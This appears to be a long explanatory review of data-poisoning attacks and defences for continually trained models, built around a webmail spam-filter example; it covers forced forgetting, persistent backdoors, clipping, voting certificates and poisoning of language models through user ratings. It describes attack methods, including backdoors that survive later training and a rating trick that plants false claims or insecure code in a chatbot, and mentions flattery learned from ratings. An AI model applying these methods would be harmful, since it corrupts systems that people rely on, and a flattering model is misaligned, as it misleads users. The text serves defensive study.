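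These costs measure how close the attacker came to his goal, not how many mistakes users would see. He could also alter every item and read the filter's weights, whereas a spammer controls only a small share of the items and cannot read the weights. The timing of the attack may matter more to a provider. The planners made large changes early, at a high cost for roughly the first 50 items, and then needed only small changes to hold the model in place. An alarm for unusual items would be most likely to catch such an attack at its start, and a provider that begins monitoring later could see little that looks unusual.

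### Making a model forget

An attacker can also use new data to destroy an old ability. Some continual learners keep no old examples, because of privacy rules or lack of storage, and rely on weight penalties such as elastic weight consolidation. Training can still move an important weight if this reduces the error on the new data by more than it increases the penalty. The system then has no old examples to measure the damage with.

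Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, tested an attack on the shuffled handwritten digits that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used. They trained a network with elastic weight consolidation on four tasks, then altered the images of the fifth so that learning them would make the network forget the first. Final accuracy on the first task was 60%, compared with 90% without the attack. Accuracy on the other old tasks stayed between 93% and 97%, and accuracy on the new task was 96%, one point lower than without the attack. Random noise reduced accuracy on the first task only to 87%.

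A developer who checked only the new task would have released this model. But developers can also test old abilities, since testing an ability takes far fewer examples than training it. An email provider that has to delete its users' old mail, for example, can still have staff write a few hundred test messages. Han and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that such a developer can check only accuracy on the new training data. Their attacker also had the training data of every task, which an outsider would seldom have.

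In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) compared a crude attack with a subtle one. Both attacks poisoned 1% to 5% of the data for a model's fourth and fifth tasks to make it forget the first. The crude attack added images from the first task with wrong labels. The subtle one used correctly labelled images from the new task, altered slightly to push the weights in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled images would.

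The table shows percentage accuracy on the first task after 3% poisoning. To limit forgetting, the model was trained with generated replay, in which a second network produces imitations of old images. The attacker who did not know the weights also did not know the network's design, but had a sample of images like those in the first task.

| Data | No attack | Subtle attack, weights known | Subtle attack, weights unknown | Crude attack |
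|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits at five rotations | 93.3 | 84.7 | 88.2 | 22.4 |
| Digits, two per task | 87.1 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 8.9 |
| House numbers, two digits per task | 71.0 | 65.0 | 61.6 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per task | 78.3 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 71.9 |

Keeping the weights secret gave little protection, and weight penalties did not prevent the damage. On the rotated digits with elastic weight consolidation, poisoning 5% of the data reduced accuracy on the first task from 63% to 56% with the subtle attack and to 33% with the crude one. The losses on CIFAR-10 were much smaller, so results on digits may not carry over to harder data.

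The subtle attack has a weaker effect but is harder to detect. Liu and Ditzler tested four standard filters that remove unusual examples. On images of zeros and ones, a distance-based filter caught up to 98% of the mislabelled images but only about 8% of the subtly altered ones, and no filter caught more than about 18% of the altered images. On CIFAR-10, the same distance-based filter caught at most 58% of the mislabelled images.

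In webmail, a spammer could carry out the crude attack by resending last year's fraudulent emails and marking them as legitimate. The spammer needs no knowledge of the filter, but the provider has a good chance of finding the attack because the labels contradict messages that its staff have already checked.

### Forgetting without access to old data

In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could make a model forget old tasks without having any of the old data. Their attacker has the model's weights and the data for its newest task, but doesn't know which protection against forgetting the developer uses. The attacker first uses the weights to construct images that the model assigns to its old classes, then looks for small changes to the new images that will make the model fail on the constructed ones after training.

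The attack worked about as well with reconstructed images as with real old ones. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, a model with elastic weight consolidation lost about 28 points of accuracy to forgetting whether the attacker used real old images or the best reconstructions, compared with 5 points without an attack. Deleting old data therefore does not stop an attacker who has the model's weights, although it may protect privacy.

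Abbasi and colleagues altered all of the last task's images and tested five weight-penalty methods on three image datasets. Their reckless attacker tries only to cause forgetting, while their cautious attacker also tries to keep the new task working so that the developer notices nothing. The table averages their results over all fifteen combinations of method and dataset. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on old tasks, in percentage points, and accuracy on the new task is measured on unaltered images. The size of the change is the most that any pixel could change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

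| Change to the new images | Forgetting | Accuracy on new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 62.1 |
| Random noise, up to 0.1 | 3.7 | 61.3 |
| Cautious attack, up to 0.1 | 11.2 | 47.4 |
| Reckless attack, up to 0.1 | 14.2 | 40.8 |
| Random noise, up to 0.3 | 13.7 | 49.0 |
| Cautious attack, up to 0.3 | 24.4 | 34.9 |
| Reckless attack, up to 0.3 | 27.1 | 26.9 |

A developer should usually notice the cautious attack, because even with the smaller changes it lowered accuracy on the new task by about 15 points. But there were exceptions. For one method on the largest dataset, forgetting rose from 14 to 26 points while accuracy on the new task fell by only two. A developer could also miss a large drop if the test images came from the same poisoned source as the training images, so developers need trusted test data for new tasks as well as old ones.

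Strengthening the weight penalty was a poor defence because it reduced the forgetting only slightly and made the model much worse at learning. Poisoning a smaller share of the images caused less forgetting, although Abbasi and colleagues report that the attack still had an effect when they altered only a small part of the data. The attack did slightly less damage when the model had already learned more tasks. When they split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks, poisoning the tenth caused 17 points of forgetting and poisoning the twentieth caused 14, compared with about 2 points or less without an attack.

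### An attacker who sees only the current task

Each of these attacks on old abilities needs old data, a sample resembling it, or the model's weights, and an ordinary user has none of these. Neither does the attacker in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2026). This attacker knows nothing about the model, has no access to earlier or later tasks, and can change only the current task's data. The learner is "exemplar-free", meaning that it keeps no past examples.

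An attacker without access to the model cannot calculate which changes would do the most harm, so he uses standard image corruptions instead, such as the noise and blur that researchers use to test image classifiers. Pawlak and colleagues found that these corruptions were enough to disrupt the whole course of training. The models did worse on tasks they had already learned and lost some of their ability to learn new ones.

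The noise results in the table above support the finding about old tasks. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 requires no knowledge of the model, yet it increased forgetting in all fifteen combinations, by 10 points on average. That is about half the increase the cautious attacker caused with full access to the weights. Noise of up to 0.1 had almost no effect, so an attacker who knows nothing about the model probably has to make larger and more visible changes.

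A likely explanation is that corruption hides the features the network normally uses to recognise objects. To learn to classify the damaged images, the network has to change the parts that detect edges and textures, and the older tasks depend on those parts too. The next task then starts from worse weights, even if its own data is clean.

If one night's bad data also makes the filter slower to learn from the following nights, the webmail provider can't repair the damage just by deleting that data from storage. It would have to restore the weights from before the bad night and repeat the later training from there.

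A dirty camera lens or a software update that compresses images too heavily could corrupt a whole batch in much the same way as an attacker would. A provider therefore has reason to look for this kind of damage even if nobody has a motive to attack, and a detector that works for one cause may work for the other.

### Detecting a poisoned task from the change in weights

Pawlak and colleagues propose a general defence framework for continual learning, along with a method for detecting poisoned tasks from task vectors. A task vector is the change in the model's weights from training on one task:

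$$\tau_t = w_t - w_{t-1}$$

It has a length, which shows how far training moved the model, and a direction, which shows which weights rose and which fell. The idea behind such a detector is that a poisoned task moves the weights in a different way from a clean one. A simple version would compare the direction of each new vector with those of earlier, trusted updates, using the cosine of the angle between them:

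$$\cos(\tau_t, \tau_s) = \frac{\tau_t \cdot \tau_s}{\lVert \tau_t \rVert \, \lVert \tau_s \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a model with only two weights, trusted updates of $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99. An update of $(-1, 3)$ would stand out because its cosine similarity is 0 with the first and about 0.14 with the second.

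This approach suits a learner that has deleted its old data, because it needs only saved weights. Because it examines the effect of the data, it could also flag a batch in which no single image looked suspicious. However, the provider has to finish training before it can check the result. A warning also applies to the whole task, so the provider must either discard many correct examples or find the bad ones another way.

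The hardest part is deciding how unusual an update must be before the detector flags it. Clean updates can look unusual too. A new kind of fraud should move the filter in a new direction, and in a network with millions of weights, even two clean updates on unrelated tasks may be almost at right angles. Whether the detector is usable therefore depends on its error rates. Suppose the webmail provider runs 365 updates a year, two of them poisoned, and the detector catches both but also flags 5% of clean updates. It would raise about 20 alarms, 18 of them false. Staff could investigate that many in a year, but if the provider rejected flagged updates automatically, it would lose about 18 nights of good data.

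A detector that examines a whole update is also better suited to attacks that corrupt most of a task, because the poisoned examples then largely determine the direction of the change. In the webmail specification, the spammer supplies at most 0.1% of a night's labels, so his effect on the whole update could easily be lost in the normal variation between nights, especially if he wants to change the treatment of just one sender.

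### Backdoors that survive later updates

Forgetting can also help the defender. If an attacker plants a backdoor during one task and the trigger never appears again, later training does nothing to preserve the network's response to it. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three ordinary backdoors in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. In their example images, the network at first relied on the trigger in the corner and classified a dog as a cat. After further tasks, it relied on the dog's face instead and classified the image correctly.

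Guo and colleagues conclude that existing backdoors are ineffective in continual learning, but their averages suggest that the backdoors weaken more slowly than this implies. With one common method, the three backdoors had average attack success rates of 73% to 75% over the five tasks. The average could have been at most 60% if they had stopped working completely after the third task. A few clean updates may therefore not be enough to remove a backdoor.

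The researchers then looked for what would make a backdoor last. They found that different tasks rely on largely separate groups of neurons, and that the neurons most important to a task change little afterwards. In one test, the weights of 200 important neurons changed by 0.05 on average over four later tasks, while those of 200 randomly chosen neurons changed by 0.36. The researchers' persistent attacks make the response to the trigger depend on these stable neurons. Weight penalties would then help preserve the backdoor too.

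In the more restricted of Guo and colleagues' two attacks, the attacker controls the training of a single task and all later training is honest. They tested it with six continual-learning methods, two network designs and three image datasets. The attack success rate averaged about 90% and was never below 82%. Accuracy on ordinary images usually fell by about four or five points, though it rose slightly in one group of tests. With a static trigger on the same CIFAR-10 tasks, the attack averaged 90%, at least 15 points above the ordinary backdoors.

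They also tested a text classifier that learned ten tasks in turn. Adding a baseball player's name to posts about hockey made the classifier label them as baseball 93% of the time on average, and 85% of the time after the last task. This is weaker evidence than the image results, because a baseball player's name is a real sign that a post is about baseball, and a model trained on clean data might sometimes make the same mistake.

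These attacks require control over part of the training process, not just false data. In the restricted version, the attacker has to run the training for one task, for instance by publishing a pretrained model that others download and continue to train. In the other, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the error during training, which could happen if a developer copies that code from a public repository. A spammer with user accounts can do neither, so lasting backdoors mainly give the webmail provider a reason to check where its starting model and training code came from.

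Guo and colleagues tried two defences on a CIFAR-10 model with an attack success rate of 90%. SentiNet looks for a small region of an image that produces the same answer when pasted onto other images, a sign that it may be a trigger. I-BAU searches for small changes to the input that cause errors and retrains the model to resist them. SentiNet reduced the attack success rate to 89.5% and accuracy on ordinary images from 83% to 81%. I-BAU reduced the success rate to 88% and accuracy to 79%.

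The attacker in this test knew which defences to expect and had trained the model to evade each of them. The result is a reason to worry about attackers who control part of the training and know how the developer will inspect the model. The test did not measure how well the two defences work against an attacker who can only submit data, and it covered only one continual-learning method and one dataset.

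## Limiting how far any one input can move the model

A spammer who knows how a provider screens its data can write messages that pass. Some defences still help, because they limit how much any one message can change the model, even a message that nobody suspects.

### Clipping a running average

Suppose the webmail provider keeps a complaint score for each sender and updates it like the reputation score in the earlier example. Each report has a value $z_t$ from 0 (no complaint) to 100 and moves the score $w_t$ 1% of the way towards that value.

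A newsletter's honest readers all report 0, but a competitor controls 5% of the reports and always sends 100. The score settles at the average of the reports, which is 5.

Now the provider clips each report. If the difference $z_t - w_t$ is more than 2, the provider treats it as 2, and if it is below −2, as −2. A false report then raises the score by only 0.02. The score settles where the two sides balance:

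$$0.05 \times 2 = 0.95 \times w, \qquad w \approx 0.105$$

The competitor would gain nothing by sending a million instead of 100. In general, if the attacker controls a share $\nu$ of the reports and the limit is $c$, the score settles at $c\,\nu/(1-\nu)$. This holds only while honest reports are the majority; otherwise the score climbs close to the attacker's value.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) finds the same ratio for a detector that flags anything too far from the centre of its past data. An attacker who supplies a share $\nu$ of that data can move the centre by at most $\nu/(1-\nu)$ of the detector's radius on average, however long the attack lasts.

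Clipping slows learning when the truth changes. Suppose the newsletter gets a new owner who sends far more mail, and honest readers start to report 10. The clipped score rises by at most 0.02 per report, and by less once it is within 2 of the new value, so after 500 reports it is still about 0.7 short. A small sender that gets five reports a day would take more than three months to receive that many. Halving the limit would halve the attacker's effect but double this delay.

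Clipping also has the same effect on a minority's reports whether they are true or false. If the newsletter really did defraud 5% of its readers and they all reported 100, the clipped score would again settle at 0.105.

The table compares clipping with two other simple defences. The second column assumes the attacker always sends 100, and the third assumes they pick the most harmful value the defence allows. The last column shows how many honest reports it takes for the score to come within 2 of a new true value of 10.

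| Defence | Always 100 | Attacker adapts | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | about 160 |
| Move 0.1% per report instead of 1% | 5 | 5 | about 1,600 |
| Clip differences at 2 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 400 |
| Reject differences above 2 | 0 | 0.105 | never |

A smaller learning rate makes the score move more slowly toward the same final value. This helps if the attack is short. After 200 reports, 5% of them false, the score would be about 4.3 at the usual rate but only 0.9 at the lower one.

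Rejecting extreme values looks best against a crude attacker but fails badly when the true value changes. Once honest readers report 10, the filter rejects all their reports and the score stays at 0. Only an attacker who sends values within 2 of the current score can then move it.

Trimming avoids that problem by comparing reports with each other instead of with the old score. The provider collects 100 reports, drops the ten highest and ten lowest, and averages the rest. This removes five false reports, and if all honest readers move to 10, the average does too. But the attacker can save up his reports and put 15 into one batch. Five of them remain among the 80 that are averaged, and the batch average rises to about 6. Trimming also removes honest reports from any group that makes up less than a tenth of a batch.

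In a network with many weights, the equivalent of clipping is to limit the length of the gradient $g$, the direction and size of the change that an example calls for:

$$g \;\rightarrow\; g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

The developer has to clip each example's gradient before averaging the gradients across a batch. Clipping just the average limits the size of the update, but one extreme example can still determine its direction.

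### Which filters held in the 2019 study

A limit on length leaves the attacker free to choose a direction, and this turned out to be a serious weakness of filters that check only the size of an input. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied logistic regression, a simple two-class model that adjusts its weights after each example. They analysed four defences:

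- The norm filter rejects inputs whose feature values are too large overall.
- The centroid filter rejects inputs that are too far from the average of the class on their label.
- The Slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages.
- With a labelling oracle, the attacker chooses the input but someone else supplies the label.

The norm filter was the weakest defence. Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker can always bring the model close to any chosen target despite this filter, and that the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The attacker sends inputs that point from the current weights towards the target and makes them small enough to pass the filter. A stricter limit on input size slows the attack but also rejects more clean examples.

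The Slab filter can prevent an attacker from reaching some target models. Suppose a spam classifier uses two features, how ordinary the wording is and how long the message is, and legitimate mail averages $(2, 0)$ while spam averages $(-2, 0)$. The filter might accept mail labelled legitimate only if the first feature is between 1 and 3, and mail labelled spam only if it is between −3 and −1. Logistic regression changes its weights in proportion to $y x$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is 1 for legitimate mail and −1 for spam. Every accepted example therefore increases the first weight, so no sequence of them can make the model treat ordinary wording as a sign of spam. The attacker can still change the weight on length, because the filter ignores that feature. The labelling oracle can likewise be a strong or weak defence, depending on whether correctly labelled inputs can push the model the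 way the attacker wants.

Wang and colleagues tested the norm, centroid and Slab filters on breast-cancer records, film reviews, handwritten ones and sevens, and pictures of bags and sandals. The attacker knew the filter and tried to reverse the model's weights with 80 to 200 poisoned examples at the end of the stream. One attack sent inputs straight towards the target, another chose the most useful example at each step, and a third optimised all the examples together. All three worked against weak filters, and the third was usually the best. A fourth attack, designed for models that train on a fixed dataset, had little effect because it did not account for the order of the data. The Slab filter could stop the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

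In a more realistic test, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions, without knowing the future data, and tried to cause errors throughout. The Slab filter was again the most effective on all four datasets. The centroid filter beat the norm filter on three of them but not on the film reviews. Most filters worked best when they kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, because stricter settings slowed learning and looser ones let the attacker move the model quickly.

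The difficulty of the task also mattered. Errors were rarest on the breast-cancer records, which have nine features, and most common on the film reviews, where the attacker could cause more errors than the number of examples he sent. Wang and colleagues give two extreme cases, both with the norm filter and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. With a single feature that reveals the answer, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. With 10,000 features, of which each clean example shows only one, he can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples, because a poisoned example can shift the model on many features at once and each clean example corrects only one.

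All the results for the centroid and Slab filters assume that the developer calculated the class averages from clean data that the attacker could not influence. An attacker who can influence that data can move the accepted region before the attack starts. A continual learner also has to update the averages when the mail changes, and recalculating them from accepted messages would let the attacker shift them. The webmail provider could instead use messages that its staff have checked, and keep them separate from the trusted test set. Wang and colleagues did not cover neural networks, backdoors or attacks on a single chosen input.

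### Voting among separately trained models

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the outcome by more than a stated amount. Tests against known attacks cannot establish this, because an untested attack might do more damage.

The best-known certificate for data poisoning comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A hash, which is a fixed calculation on an example's content, determines which part the example belongs to. If the developer instead assigned examples in order of arrival, one extra example would shift all later ones into different parts and affect every model.

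Suppose 50 models vote on a message, with 35 for "legitimate" and 15 for "spam". Each poisoned example reaches one model, and the proof assumes the worst, that a single one is enough to make that model vote however the attacker likes. Nine poisoned examples can change the vote to 26 to 24, so the answer stays the same. Ten can produce a tie. In general, a prediction survives $k$ poisoned examples if the winner's votes $V_1$ and the runner-up's votes $V_2$ satisfy

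$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

The count covers examples that the attacker adds or removes. Altering an example counts as one removal and one addition, so it can affect two models.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Those numbers equal about 0.8% of MNIST's 60,000 training images and 0.02% of CIFAR-10's 50,000. Training more models would allow a larger margin, but each would have less data, and CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from a small sample.

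*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general reason for this difference. It conjectures that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get an answer right, no method can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $N$. If this is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn from as little data as possible. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by giving each example to several models in a planned pattern. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger works only because of poisoned training data.

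Fifty models are far too few for the attack budget in the webmail specification, since a spammer with 14,000 labels could affect all of them. If the provider gave all of an account's labels to the same model, 500 accounts could affect at most 500 models. But withstanding 500 changed votes requires a margin of 1,001 votes, and therefore more than 1,000 models, each trained on about a thousandth of the data. The models would also need separate replay buffers, because a poisoned example in a shared buffer would reach them all.

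### Separating the models by time

Wang and Feizi instead divide the data by arrival time to obtain their guarantee against attacks of limited duration. Each night the provider trains one new model on the last $n$ nights of data and combines the predictions of the latest $k$ models by vote. An attack lasting $\tau$ nights can affect at most $\tau + n - 1$ models.

If each model trains on two nights of data, an eight-night attack reaches nine models, so it cannot overturn a 35 to 15 vote. The 14-night attack in the webmail specification reaches 15 models, so a vote is guaranteed to withstand any such attack only if its margin is at least 31, as in a 41 to 9 vote.

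This defence also slows adaptation. When a new kind of fraud appears, it takes 26 nights before the models that have learned about it can outvote the older ones among the 50. The provider could shorten the delay by letting fewer models vote, but then a shorter attack could affect a majority of them.

### An attacker who watches every update

These certificates compare the results of training on clean and poisoned data. They do not describe how far an attacker could push a single model by watching it and reacting as it updates after every example. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for this case. The attacker uses the model's full history to choose each poisoned example, but can poison each incoming example only with the same fixed probability and must choose poisoned examples from a bounded set.

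The framework bounds the attacker's long-run average gain. Let $\ell(w)$ be the harm when the model is in state $w$, and let $w'$ be its state after the next example. For any function $\lambda$ that the defender chooses, the average harm cannot exceed

$$\max_{w,\,z} \; \Big( \mathbb{E}[\lambda(w')] - \lambda(w) + \ell(w) \Big)$$

where $z$ is the attacker's choice and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over whether the next example is honest or poisoned. Over a long stream, the changes in $\lambda$ add up to the difference between its last and first values, which becomes negligible once divided by the number of steps. What remains is the average harm.

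The unclipped complaint score shows how this works. Take the score itself as the harm and choose $\lambda(w) = 100w$. Honest reports are 0 and 5% of reports are false, so the expected next score is $0.99w + 0.0005z$. The expression in brackets becomes

$$100\,(0.99w + 0.0005z) - 100w + w = 0.05z$$

Since $z$ cannot exceed 100, the average score cannot exceed 5. The competitor may wait, react to the score or change tactics, but in the long run he can't do better than always sending 100.

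The difficult part is finding a good $\lambda$ for a real learning algorithm. Bose and colleagues did this for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. Their classifiers use a penalty of strength $\sigma$ that shrinks the weights at each step and keeps the length of the weight vector below $1/\sigma$. A stronger penalty limits how far an attacker can move the weights, but it also limits how much the classifier can learn.

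The tests used pairs of classes from three image datasets, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. The learning rate and penalty came from tuning on other pairs, such as fours and nines before a test on ones and sevens. The attacks included flipped labels and inputs calculated from the model's current weights, and the loss always stayed below the certified limit. Poor choices of learning rate and penalty left the model much more vulnerable, so a developer can use the certificate to choose these settings even without relying on the exact bound.

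In the test on estimating averages, Bose and colleagues added random noise to each update and report that this greatly reduced the error under attack. It is unclear why this should help, because independent noise does not reduce the attacker's influence on the estimate and adds error of its own.

The guarantee depends on the assumption of a fixed probability, which prevents the attacker from choosing when to act. It therefore doesn't cover a spammer who saves all his reports for one night. A limit on the long-run average would also allow one very bad night.

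### Attacks on whole tasks

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a model that learns a series of tasks with a weight penalty such as elastic weight consolidation, while an attacker who knows the model and the current data poisons some of the tasks. Whether the error still falls to zero as the number of tasks grows depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how strongly, and whether the attack shifts the data in a consistent direction or only adds noise that averages to zero.

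| Poisoned tasks | Strength per task | Kind of change | Can the error fall to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Consistent shift | Not guaranteed |
| A constant share | Grows with the number of tasks | Either | Not guaranteed |
| A fixed number | Grows with the number of tasks | Either | Yes, with detection |
| A constant share | Limited | Noise only | Yes |

The first result comes from a running average much like the complaint score. If the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to the answers in every task, a model that keeps learning ends up wrong by $\Delta$. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also prevents the model from correcting its initial error. In the second case, averaging over $T$ tasks divides the variance of the noise by $T$, which does not help if the variance grows in proportion to $T$.

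These negative results are less discouraging than they may seem. Hu and Duan's proof assumes that every task is poisoned, so the right answer can't be found from the data. The proof also covers only weight penalties, not clipping or trimming, and counts any lasting error as failure. The clipped complaint score also fails by that standard, although an error of 0.105 on a 100-point scale would hardly matter.

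For a fixed number of poisoned tasks, Hu and Duan propose a detector based on the last two updates. A large update may come from a poisoned task or from a clean one that corrects earlier damage. The detector combines the two updates in a way that cancels the influence of the model's earlier state, so a high score means that at least one of the two tasks is suspicious. Because the score doesn't identify which one, the system discards both updates and restores the model from before them.

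Hu and Duan prove a bound for linear models in which all tasks share the same correct weights and the attacker changes only the answers, not the inputs. With $K$ poisoned tasks out of $T$, and a chance $\varepsilon$ of ever flagging clean tasks by mistake, the final error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{K^2}{\varepsilon T}$$

Ten poisoned tasks give a bound 100 times as high as one poisoned task does, and it takes 100 times as many tasks to bring the bound back down. Reducing false alarms also raises the bound, because the detector then has to let larger changes through. Assuming shared weights excludes real drift, which would look like an attack.

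Hu and Duan split CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten at random. The detector found every attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of a model that was never attacked. Without the detector, the attacks slowed learning but left no clear sign in the accuracy curve, so a provider watching only accuracy could have missed them.

If the attacker poisons many tasks with noise, discarding them would leave little to learn from. Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty to protect the directions in which the attacker's noise would do the most damage. They prove that, in a special case, the model learns faster than with the standard penalty, and in their CIFAR-100 test it lost less accuracy. A method with a replay buffer did better than elastic weight consolidation when only ten tasks were poisoned, probably because its stored examples were clean. It did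 much worse when attacks were frequent.

### How far the proofs are from language models

Most of this theory covers linear models. Bose and colleagues' closest test to a chatbot trained a linear model to predict how helpful an answer is, using features from BERT, an older language model that stayed fixed. Hu and Duan's CIFAR-100 test also trained only a final linear layer. Their detector must store about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights, or about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ numbers for 7 billion weights. An approximation reduces this to a small multiple of $p$, but the proof for linear models would not apply to a full language model.

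Voting also works with nonlinear models, but it was designed for systems that choose one answer from a short list. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. A certificate for the tenth token no longer holds if the attacker can change the second. The model also chooses each token from about 50,000 options, so the number of possible outputs is very large.

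*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts voting to this setting by separating two guarantees. Stability means that an attacker cannot change the output, while validity means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 35 of 50 models vote for "water" as the next token, 15 for "soap" and none for "ammonia". An attacker could replace "water" with "soap" by changing ten votes, but would have to switch 18 votes from "water" to "ammonia" to make "ammonia" win. The output is therefore stable against nine poisoned examples and valid against 17.

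This method certified an AI agent's tool commands against changes to up to 0.5% of its training data. For models trained on human preferences, it certified stability for eight tokens, which is only a few words. More than 90% of outputs remained valid against nine poisoned examples over sequences of at least 20 tokens. Voting also reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to less than 6%.

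The main practical obstacle is that every model has to run for every token, so 50 models need about 50 times as much computation as one. Ghitu and Wicker reduced the delay by training only part of each model separately, but this weakened the guarantees. Voting also can't protect against a backdoor in a pretrained model that all 50 start from, because the backdoor could influence every vote.

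## Learning from user ratings and conversations

Suppose the webmail provider adds a chat assistant that answers questions and drafts replies. Proofs of robustness for language models cover only short outputs, so the provider's main defense is to control which ratings and conversations it trains on. Ratings seem safer than spam labels because the model writes the text rather than the user.

### How a rating changes the model

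Preference tuning trains a language model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In the older approach, the developer first trains a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, usually with the PPO algorithm, to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Newer methods train the language model directly on the ratings.

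Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, where a user has preferred one to the other. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability that the current model gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before tuning, so $r$ measures how much more likely tuning has made an answer. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

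Before tuning, both values of $r$ are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and to 0.01 when $\beta$ is 1. At 0.1, training continues to widen the gap between the answers' probabilities, while at 1 it almost stops doing so. A low $\beta$ therefore lets ratings change the model more.

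Chat users usually rate one answer at a time, which suits Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO makes an answer more likely after a thumbs-up and less likely after a thumbs-down. It compares the answer's $r$ with a baseline that measures how far the whole model has moved, and the update shrinks when $r$ is far from that baseline in either direction.

Neither method checks whether an answer is true or good for the user, so honest ratings could contribute to the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update of GPT-4o.

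### What one user can teach a model

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested the usual reasons developers have often assumed that a few hostile users do little harm. These are that many honest ratings dilute the bad ones, that preference tuning changes a model's style more than its knowledge, and that users cannot dictate the answers they rate. The attacker in their tests controls only his own prompts and ratings.

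The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approves the false one when it appears. The model has now written the false statement itself, and the provider records an ordinary positive rating. The choice is random because a user can't reward an answer the model never gives, and rewarding one it always gives teaches it little. When Hillel and colleagues tried such prompts, GPT-5 produced the attacker's statement 43% of the time, and two open models with 7 billion parameters did so 47% and 68% of the time.

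For the main experiments, they simulated the resulting feedback and used KTO to tune Zephyr-7B-beta, one of the open models, on 2,000 examples. They poisoned 10% of these and took the rest from a public collection of ordinary ratings. One false claim described an invented animal as real. In multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. When the attacker's prompts also included the question he wanted to influence, it did so 65% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

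Mixing the poisoned examples with many clean ones did not prevent the attack either. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model the same way, while clean ratings on other subjects push in unrelated directions and cancel little of the effect. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data grows. As in pretraining, clean data should help more when it contradicts the poisoned data, so honest ratings should help more on subjects that many users rate.

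The other results show how much the attack depends on the test, the goal and the training method.

| Attacker's goal | Method | Poisoned examples | Type of question | Unwanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 11% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Open | 5% |
| Invented animal or false news | KTO | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open | Mostly unchanged |
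| False claims, preliminary test | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open | 16% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 53% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Open | 60% |

The false claims rarely appeared in answers to open questions, the kind people usually ask a chatbot. Even when half of a 10,000-example dataset was poisoned, only 16% of these answers repeated the claims. Hillel and colleagues call the effect under DPO "comparable" to that under KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. Their wording also leaves it unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase.

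Preference tuning can plant a false claim in a model's open answers. When the researchers put false answers directly into the training data, as only someone inside the company could, the model repeated them in 93% of open answers. The indirect method available to ordinary users mostly fails to plant false claims. It worked much better for insecure code, where the model learned to switch off a check on the identity of the website it was contacting. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

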